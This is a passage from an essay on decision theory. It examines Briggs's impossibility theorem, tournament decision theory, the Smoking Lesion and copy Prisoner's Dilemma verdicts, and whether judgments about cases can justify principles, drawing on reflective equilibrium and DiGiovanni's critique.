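where the states are possible situations outside the agent's control. In Newcomb's problem with a 99 percent accurate predictor, the ratings are:

| | Self who took one box | Self who took both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of one box | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Rating of both boxes | $991,000 | $11,000 |

Evidential decision theory compares the ratings that the selves give their own choices, $990,000 and $11,000. Causal decision theory averages each row, weighted by the agent's initial probabilities of choosing each option. Both selves rate taking both boxes $1,000 higher than taking one, so the weights don't affect which option ranks higher.

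The weights do matter in *Death in Damascus*. Death has predicted whether a traveller will be in Aleppo or Damascus and will be waiting there. The self who chose either city would rather be in the other. Under the causal formula, the traveller should go to whichever city they initially thought they were less likely to choose, which seems a poor reason to go there. Arif Ahmed added the option of paying a small fee to let an unpredictable coin decide. Half the travellers who pay survive and almost all who don't pay die, but under causal decision theory the traveller should not pay.

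Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory avoids some of these results by having each self compare its own choice with the average of all the options. But *Tournament Decision Theory* describes a variant with a third city, Babylon, and these ratings:

| | Self who chose Aleppo | Self who chose Damascus | Self who chose Babylon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 | −1 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | −1 |
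| Babylon | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The selves who chose Aleppo and Damascus rate their choices well below average. The self who chose Babylon rates every option equally, so Babylon is exactly average and benchmark theory selects it. Yet no self rates Babylon above any other city, and two rate it far below another.

### Briggs's two conditions

*Tournament Decision Theory* restates Briggs's conditions roughly as follows:

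- Pareto: if every self rates A at least as highly as B, and at least one rates it higher, the theory must rank A above B.
- Self-sovereignty: whether the theory ranks A above B must depend only on the ratings given by the selves who chose A and B.

The Pareto condition rules out any theory that selects an option like Babylon. Under self-sovereignty, the opinions of a self who chose some third option cannot determine the choice between A and B.

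A small example is enough to show that they conflict. Suppose an agent has three options, and the selves who chose A and B both rate those two options equally:

| | Self who chose A | Self who chose B | Self who chose C, first problem | Self who chose C, second problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first problem, the Pareto condition requires the theory to rank A above B, because the self who chose C prefers A to B and the others are indifferent. In the second, it requires the theory to rank B above A. But the selves who chose A and B give the same ratings in both problems, so self-sovereignty requires a theory that ranks A above B in the first problem to do so in the second, and no theory can satisfy both conditions.

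Each of the theories above violates one of the conditions. Evidential decision theory and benchmark theory rank A and B equally in both problems, which violates Pareto. Causal decision theory ranks A above B in the first problem and B above A in the second, provided the agent gives C some initial probability, so it violates self-sovereignty.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion suspected that the result depends on discarding information, because some voting paradoxes disappear once voters report how strongly they prefer each candidate. Another replied that Briggs's theorem also applies to theories that use this information. The example confirms this, since its ratings are full numerical utilities and the conditions still conflict.

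A third objection in the discussion was that the conditions cannot distinguish causal decision theory from a perverse version that always chooses the worst option. The reply was that Briggs had proposed only two necessary conditions, not a complete test. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but it means that if two theories both fail the conditions, that is no reason to think they are equally bad.

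The Pareto condition also requires any theory that meets it to rank taking both boxes first in Newcomb's problem, because both future selves rate the options by the causal formula and so rate that one higher. A one-boxer can reject the condition for the same reason they reject the dominance argument, so it adds little to a causal theorist's case against evidential decision theory.

Briggs argues that the conflict rarely matters, because the future selves agree in most situations. The argument relies on the *tickle defence*. In the smoking lesion, for example, Susan can already feel her urge to smoke. If the medical condition influences her choice only through that urge, she learns nothing more about her risk of cancer by smoking, and evidential and causal reasoning both allow her to smoke.

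Later philosophers have tried to extend this agreement by modelling how an agent's beliefs change during deliberation. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) concludes that Simon Huttegger's version of this approach cannot reconcile the two theories without further, questionable assumptions, especially in Death in Damascus. The future selves may therefore disagree in exactly the cases where theorists want a criterion.

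### When the conditions leave too few theories

McAllister's criteria for M were useful because some functions satisfied them, but no theory satisfies all of Briggs's conditions. Anyone who believes that an acceptable theory exists therefore has to drop or weaken one of the conditions. The theorem does not determine which one, so the theorist needs a separate reason to choose.

Impossibility results are common in the study of voting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, most specialists now use them to examine the trade-offs between procedures and see what relaxing an assumption makes possible. Much current work looks for *characterisation theorems*, which show that exactly one procedure or class of procedures satisfies a set of plausible conditions. The entry gives Kenneth May's 1952 result on majority rule as an early example.

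*Tournament Decision Theory* proves a similar theorem about decision theories, which comes close to what McAllister wanted. The paper strengthens self-sovereignty so that the ranking of A and B may depend only on the ratings that the self who chooses A and the self who chooses B give to those two options. It follows that the ranking can depend only on how highly each self rates its own choice.

We can show this by adding an option C whose self rates C as highly as A's self rates A, with these two selves giving each other's choices equal ratings. A and C then tie because nothing distinguishes them in a direct comparison, so A must compare with B exactly as C does. But the comparison between C and B does not involve what A's self thinks of B or what B's self thinks of A, so those ratings cannot affect how A compares with B.

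The rating a self gives its own choice is that choice's evidential expected utility. Apart from trivial rules, such as ranking all options equally, evidential decision theory is therefore the only reasonable candidate that meets the condition.

An evidential theorist could present this as a proof of the theory from a general principle that mentions neither boxes nor predictors. *Tournament Decision Theory* treats it as bad news, because evidential decision theory takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The paper instead proposes comparing options in pairs, like teams in a tournament. Option X beats option Y if

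V_X(X) − V_X(Y) > V_Y(Y) − V_Y(X)

which roughly means that the agent would regret choosing X less than choosing Y. The permissible options are the smallest group whose members beat every option outside it. In Newcomb's problem, this selects both boxes. It also selects the coin in Ahmed's case and never selects Babylon in the example above.

This theory doesn't give each option a single score, so the characterisation theorem doesn't apply to it. However, it violates Pareto in the three-option example by treating A and B as equal. It can also do badly on average winnings. Suppose a reliable predictor puts $10,000 in box A if it expects the agent to take A. If it expects the agent to take B, it puts $1,000 in B and pays $1,000,000 into the agent's bank account. People who take B tend to get $1,001,000, and people who take A tend to get $10,000. The tournament theory recommends A, because someone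 who took A would have lost $10,000 by switching, while someone who took B would have lost only $1,000.

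## Whether judgments about cases may count as evidence

*Tournament Decision Theory* rejects evidential decision theory for taking one box. In doing so, it lets a *verdict*, a judgment about which action is right in a particular decision problem, outweigh a general argument. Decision theorists often openly fit a theory to the answers they expect from it, and a popular philosophical method allows this. Nesov's charge of cheating assumes that they should not.

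### The Smoking Lesion and the copy

Theorists often rely on a verdict about the Smoking Lesion, a case that *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) discusses alongside Newcomb's problem. Susan enjoys smoking, which is harmless in her world, but she does not know whether she has the lesion that causes both cancer and a taste for smoking.

Suppose smoking is worth $1,000 to her and staying free of cancer is worth $1,000,000. Suppose also that 80 percent of smokers get cancer, compared with 10 percent of non-smokers. The evidential formula gives

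EU(smoke) = 0.2 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $201,000

EU(refrain) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 = $900,000

and so advises her to refrain. The causal formula treats her health as independent of her choice. If p is the probability that she will stay free of cancer, smoking is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000 and refraining is worth $1,000,000p, so she should smoke.

These calculations have the same form as those in Newcomb's problem, where opinion is divided. Yet most people think Susan should smoke, because refraining would only spare her some bad news. Many of the same people think an agent should cooperate with its copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although the causal formula recommends defecting.

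| | Smoking Lesion | Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | smoke | defect |
| Evidential decision theory | refrain | cooperate |
| Functional decision theory | smoke | cooperate |

(The entry for evidential decision theory assumes that the tickle defence fails.)

Theorists regularly count a decision theory's answers in particular cases as evidence for or against it. Briggs wrote in 2010 that causal decision theory gives "the right answer" in the Smoking Lesion, and cited other authors' examples in which evidential decision theory is right and causal decision theory is wrong. Kment holds that Newcomb cases support the causal theory, that examples by Arif Ahmed support the evidential theory, and that we need a new account "to get all cases right".

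In *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, Sylvester Kollin goes further and takes it as a primitive that a reasonable theory recommends cooperating with a similar opponent, even one that is not an exact copy. Kollin addresses the argument for conditional probability only to people who already want their agents to cooperate, and does not present this starting point as a discovery about rationality. Kollin gives the Smoking Lesion much less weight, arguing that Susan should smoke if the tickle defence works and is not really making a choice if it doesn't.

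Only functional decision theory matches both verdicts of a theorist who would smoke and cooperate, and only causal decision theory matches both verdicts of one who, like Schwarz, would smoke and defect. Scoring theories by counting matches would therefore give each theorist the theory they already favour.

### Adjusting principles and verdicts to each other

Nelson Goodman proposed a more careful way of using judgments about cases. A person starts with some judgments and looks for principles that would account for them. Where a judgment and a principle conflict, the person revises whichever seems less credible, and continues until the judgments and principles agree. Goodman wanted to justify rules of inference this way, and John Rawls later brought the method into ethics and named it *reflective equilibrium* (Beisbart and Brun 2024, *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*).

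Suppose someone thinks that Susan should smoke and that an agent should cooperate with its copy. They try the principle "judge an act by what it causes", which fits the first verdict but not the second. They can give up the second verdict, or change the principle to "judge an act by what would follow if your algorithm returned it". The new principle fits both. But it also recommends taking the box with the visible bomb in MacAskill's case. If they cannot accept that, they have to change the principle again.

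The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls reflective equilibrium the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Rawls wanted to start from *considered judgments*, which people make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. These can be about particular cases or general principles, and all of them can be revised. In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, a person only tidies up their initial judgments. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant theories from other fields.

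A defender of the method can point out that general principles are not obviously safer than verdicts about cases. "Never choose a dominated action" sounds undeniable, but almost everyone rejects it as stated after considering a driver who can pay $10 to save a windshield worth $1,000, because they judge that she should pay. A theorist who refused to count such judgments as evidence might have kept the bad principle.

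The reasoning risks circularity when the background theories come from the same verdicts as the principles. Norman Daniels therefore proposed an *independence constraint*, under which a background theory can add support to a principle only if it rests partly on judgments other than the ones the principle already explains. Otherwise, the theorist counts the same judgments twice. Some critics think the constraint is unnecessary, because someone who invented background beliefs to suit their verdicts would not be following the method anyway.

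### How much depends on the starting point

People who start with different judgments may reach different equilibria. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a formal model of the process that makes it possible to measure this. In the model, an agent has a set of commitments and a theory, and adjusts each in turn to raise a weighted score with three parts:

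- account, or how well the theory fits the commitments;
- systematicity, or how much follows from how few principles;
- faithfulness, or how close the commitments stay to the initial ones.

Later simulations with this model used weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 for these parts, and randomly generated arguments about seven sentences. Of the 13,621 starting points that led to a full equilibrium, 10,440 (77 percent) led to only one. The simulations also compared pairs of agents who faced the same arguments from different starting points. Among the 2,444 pairs in which each agent had a single equilibrium, only 648 (27 percent) reached the same one. The process did reduce conflict, raising the share of pairs with compatible commitments from 7 percent to 31 percent. But in simulations that covered every possible starting point, every sentence was accepted in some equilibrium and rejected in another.

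Baumgaertner and Lassiter, in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, also found convergence difficult, using a different model. Each agent is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but the community rarely settles on a small number of equilibria.

The sentences in the seven-sentence simulations have no content and the agents do not talk to each other, so the percentages can't be used to predict how often decision theorists would agree. Still, the models make it plausible that two people could follow the method properly and one end up with causal decision theory, the other with functional decision theory. In such cases, Thomas Scanlon advises going back to where the two lines of thought diverged and asking who made the better decision. Here, they diverge over whether to hold the copy's choice fixed, which is what the theorists were already arguing about.

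Timothy Williamson raises a different problem in *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024). He argues that many judgments about cases come from heuristics, quick rules of thumb that usually work but sometimes mislead us. A philosopher who complicates a theory to match every such judgment is overfitting, and may be building a heuristic's errors into the theory. Williamson thinks that in philosophy, as in science, a simple theory with a good general record can be better than a complicated one that fits perfectly, but he does not conclude that philosophers should ignore cases. On this view, a decision theory could survive a wrong-looking answer in the Smoking Lesion, but only if it had enough other support.

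### Verdicts as claims about reasons

DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, makes a more radical objection, which applies even if our verdicts are consistent and carefully considered. He gives the example of a clever friend who has just played a new dice game at a casino. The rules were too complicated for the friend to work out the odds, but playing seemed "super intuitive", so the friend assigned higher probabilities to the winning outcomes and concluded that playing maximised expected value.

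The friend has used the decision about whether to play to choose the probabilities, which are supposed to help us make that decision. Nesov accused McAllister of doing nearly the same thing with M.

In a second version, the friend pays $1 to play and gets $3 if a fair die comes up even. The expected gain is 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. The friend now has a reason to play that we can assess by checking the die and the payout.

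DiGiovanni's argument depends on what a verdict means. To say that I should choose A is to say that I have decisive reasons to choose A. If my verdict is justified, those reasons justify it, so my feeling that I should choose A adds nothing to them. But a consideration such as "A would certainly cause better consequences than B" does not imply that some deeper reason exists, so it can provide justification directly if we find it compelling.

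Verdicts can still help us *discover* reasons. Susan's case suggests that we should not "manage the news", meaning choose an act to get evidence of a good outcome. The copy's case suggests that it matters if the other player is logically guaranteed to make the same choice. DiGiovanni would then set the verdicts aside and ask whether each consideration is convincing. The two considerations appear to conflict, since cooperating because it guarantees the copy's cooperation also looks like managing the news. Someone who cannot explain the difference might have to accept managing the news.

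He rejects reflective equilibrium if it lets verdicts about cases support principles directly, but accepts it if going back and forth between cases and principles is only a way to find reasons. In a comment on another post, DiGiovanni quotes the philosopher Howard Nye for the similar view that our reactions to cases may suggest a principle, but the principle's own plausibility has to support it.

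### "I am my algorithm"

Functional decision theory avoids news management by identifying you with your decision algorithm. You are then present wherever the algorithm runs, so your choice determines what your copy does. DiGiovanni asks why he should think of himself as an algorithm when he seems to be "just, well, a human". He suspects that many supporters adopt this view of themselves because it leads to cooperation. He cites a 2017 paper by Ben Levinstein and Soares, which proposes that agents think of themselves this way and then argues for the theory mainly by showing that it handles various cases correctly.

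Daniels could make the same criticism without giving up reflective equilibrium. A theory of what an agent is would be a useful background theory if it had independent support, but it violates the independence constraint if its only support is the judgment that agents should cooperate with their copies.

The charge is less convincing against Yudkowsky and Soares because they defend the theory with a reason rather than a bare verdict. They argue that its followers do well. DiGiovanni rejects this reason because people disagree about what doing well means.

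The question "Am I an algorithm?" is also easier to answer in Dai's formalism, where the agent is an algorithm by definition. But this does not settle how one run should reason, because a run can know that it is executing a certain algorithm without identifying itself with every other run of it.

DiGiovanni thinks arguments about reasons can support surprising conclusions. Wolfgang Spohn, for example, defended one-boxing in 2012 without relying on its intuitive appeal. He suggested that an agent who deliberates in front of the boxes is discovering a decision it had already committed to. On this view, the earlier commitment influenced the prediction, so even causal decision theory recommends taking one box. Spohn admitted that it sounds strange to have decided something without thinking about it, but a critic can examine that claim separately from the verdict in favor of one-boxing.

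### Reasons we cannot put into words

A verdict might be evidence of good reasons that we can't yet state. A chess grandmaster may see that White is better before they can explain why. In *When do intuitions need to be reliable?*, DiGiovanni accepts that a grandmaster's intuition of this kind is good evidence, unlike a beginner's, because the grandmaster has had years of feedback from wins and losses. He calls an intuition used this way a *predictor*, and contrasts it with a *normative expression*, which reports how compelling something seems.

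DiGiovanni doubts that we have had enough feedback about decision theory. We often find the reasons behind our verdicts soon after meeting a case if they are easy to state, so we have some experience with those. But this defence of verdicts depends on reasons that take years to articulate, and we rarely find those. He says he would change his mind if well-designed studies showed that people's verdicts usually anticipated good reasons discovered later.

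Disagreement limits how reliable the verdicts can be. Among the *Scientific American* readers who chose an option in Newcomb's problem, 71 percent took one box and 29 percent took both, so 71 percent were right if one-boxing is right, and 29 percent if two-boxing is. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry also reports a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, in which the order and framing of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. People agree much more about the Smoking Lesion, so their verdicts on it could be highly reliable, but agreement doesn't prove that they are.

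This reply creates a difficulty for DiGiovanni's own method. He holds that it makes no sense to ask whether a normative expression is reliable, so intuitions about reasons aren't subject to the reliability test that verdicts fail. But he notes that for normative realists, who believe in facts about what we ought to do, reporting how compelling a principle seems amounts to predicting one of those facts. A realist can therefore ask for the track record of our intuitions about principles too, and nobody has one. DiGiovanni would still have his argument about what verdicts mean, but he couldn't claim that intuitions about principles are more reliable than verdicts.

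### Regress and particular reasons

If verdicts need reasons, those reasons might seem to need further reasons, and so on forever. DiGiovanni gives two possible answers. Reasons could support each other by fitting together, while verdicts still get no weight. Or some reasons could need no further support, a view called *foundationalism*. In the dice game, for example, it seems arbitrary to give one side of an apparently fair die a higher probability than another, and he sees no need for a deeper argument.

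The foundations are harder to agree on in the disputed cases. "If A would certainly cause better consequences than B, prefer A" is one of DiGiovanni's examples of a compelling reason, and he allows that such reasons are fallible. It recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Spencer and Wells object to causal dominance with cases like the one in which an agent can have $40 for certain, but the causal formula favours a box that the agent should expect to find empty. DiGiovanni could use this case to discover a competing reason, such as "do not choose what you expect to be worthless once you have chosen it". He would then have to compare the two reasons without giving any weight to the verdict that the agent should take the $40. It is hard to see how he could do this except by asking which reason matters more in this case.

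*Particularists* in epistemology raise a related challenge by asking how we could find criteria for knowledge without first assuming that we know some particular things. DiGiovanni answers that we can examine the proposed criteria themselves, though he worries that this seems too easy and that he may be missing something. He also points out that he is not ranking general principles above particular judgments. "The other player is guaranteed to cooperate if and only if I do" can be a reason even though it is about one situation, and "Always cooperate with copies" is a verdict even though it is general.

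The distinction is less clear than it appears. A causal theorist can agree that the two choices are guaranteed to match but deny that this is a reason to cooperate. To answer, DiGiovanni has to judge that the guarantee counts in favour of cooperating here. That is narrower than judging that the agent should cooperate, since other considerations might outweigh the guarantee, but it is still a judgment about what matters in a case.

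A reader of *When do intuitions need to be reliable?* suggested that verdicts about rational choice could be direct evidence about what "rational" means, just as philosophers who judge that someone in a story lacks knowledge may need no reason beyond their understanding of the word "knowledge". DiGiovanni replied that basic normative attitudes are more than facts about meaning. Someone who understands the word "bad" but does not see why suffering is bad has made a normative error, not a linguistic one. One-boxers and two-boxers likewise seem to disagree about more than the meaning of "rational".

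### What winning could support in the 2010 exchange

We can tell from the payoffs, without any special intuition, that the runs in Dai's game should return different letters, since 20 is more than 0. The payoffs also show what the agent that can take $5 or $10 should do. A theorist who holds either view can therefore reject a complete procedure because it loses in these games.

Such failures can also guide the search for a better decision procedure. For example, the proof-searching agent's choice of $5 showed the need for something like Nesov's chicken rule, which Benson-Tilsen's theorem supports on separate grounds.

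Using a win as support for M is a different matter. M's values are predictions about what would happen, and the agent is supposed to choose an output because of them. McAllister reversed this order when he wrote M by hand, as the friend at the casino did. The earlier version of his M won the same 20 while making an impossible prediction, so the win could not show that the predictions were sound.

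McAllister noticed the surgery test, one of his three criteria, while examining a function that he already knew would win. Both DiGiovanni and a defender of reflective equilibrium can accept this as a way of finding a criterion. But to justify the criteria, McAllister needed reasons that would convince someone who did not know which functions win.

He had such a reason for accuracy, because a prediction should be true whatever it leads the agent to do. His case for the other two was weaker, since people who believe in logical correlation do not find surgery persuasive, and the binary criterion only seemed plausible. Winning could not supply the missing reasons, because an uncertain M with suitable tilts also wins.

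The criteria eliminate every loser, which fits a judgment that everyone in the discussion shared. A defender of reflective equilibrium can count this as support for the criteria, though only weak support, since it comes from one game. DiGiovanni considers it a useful result about the criteria but not a reason to accept them.

The two views also differ when the criteria allow a poor result. In the matching-button game, the criteria allow an M that leads both players to press the worse button. Someone seeking reflective equilibrium might revise the criteria until they excluded this M. But this M's predictions are correct, even under surgery, so DiGiovanni's approach gives no reason to call it a bad predictor. The fault would lie in letting each player choose separately based on those predictions, which is the part of UDT1 that Dai replaced.

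In the Prisoner's Dilemma with different inputs, the criteria lead to mutual defection. Kollin could count this against the criteria, while Schwarz could count it in their favour. The payoffs alone do not determine whether to hold the other player's choice fixed. On DiGiovanni's view, neither verdict is evidence about the criteria until someone gives a reason for or against holding that choice fixed.
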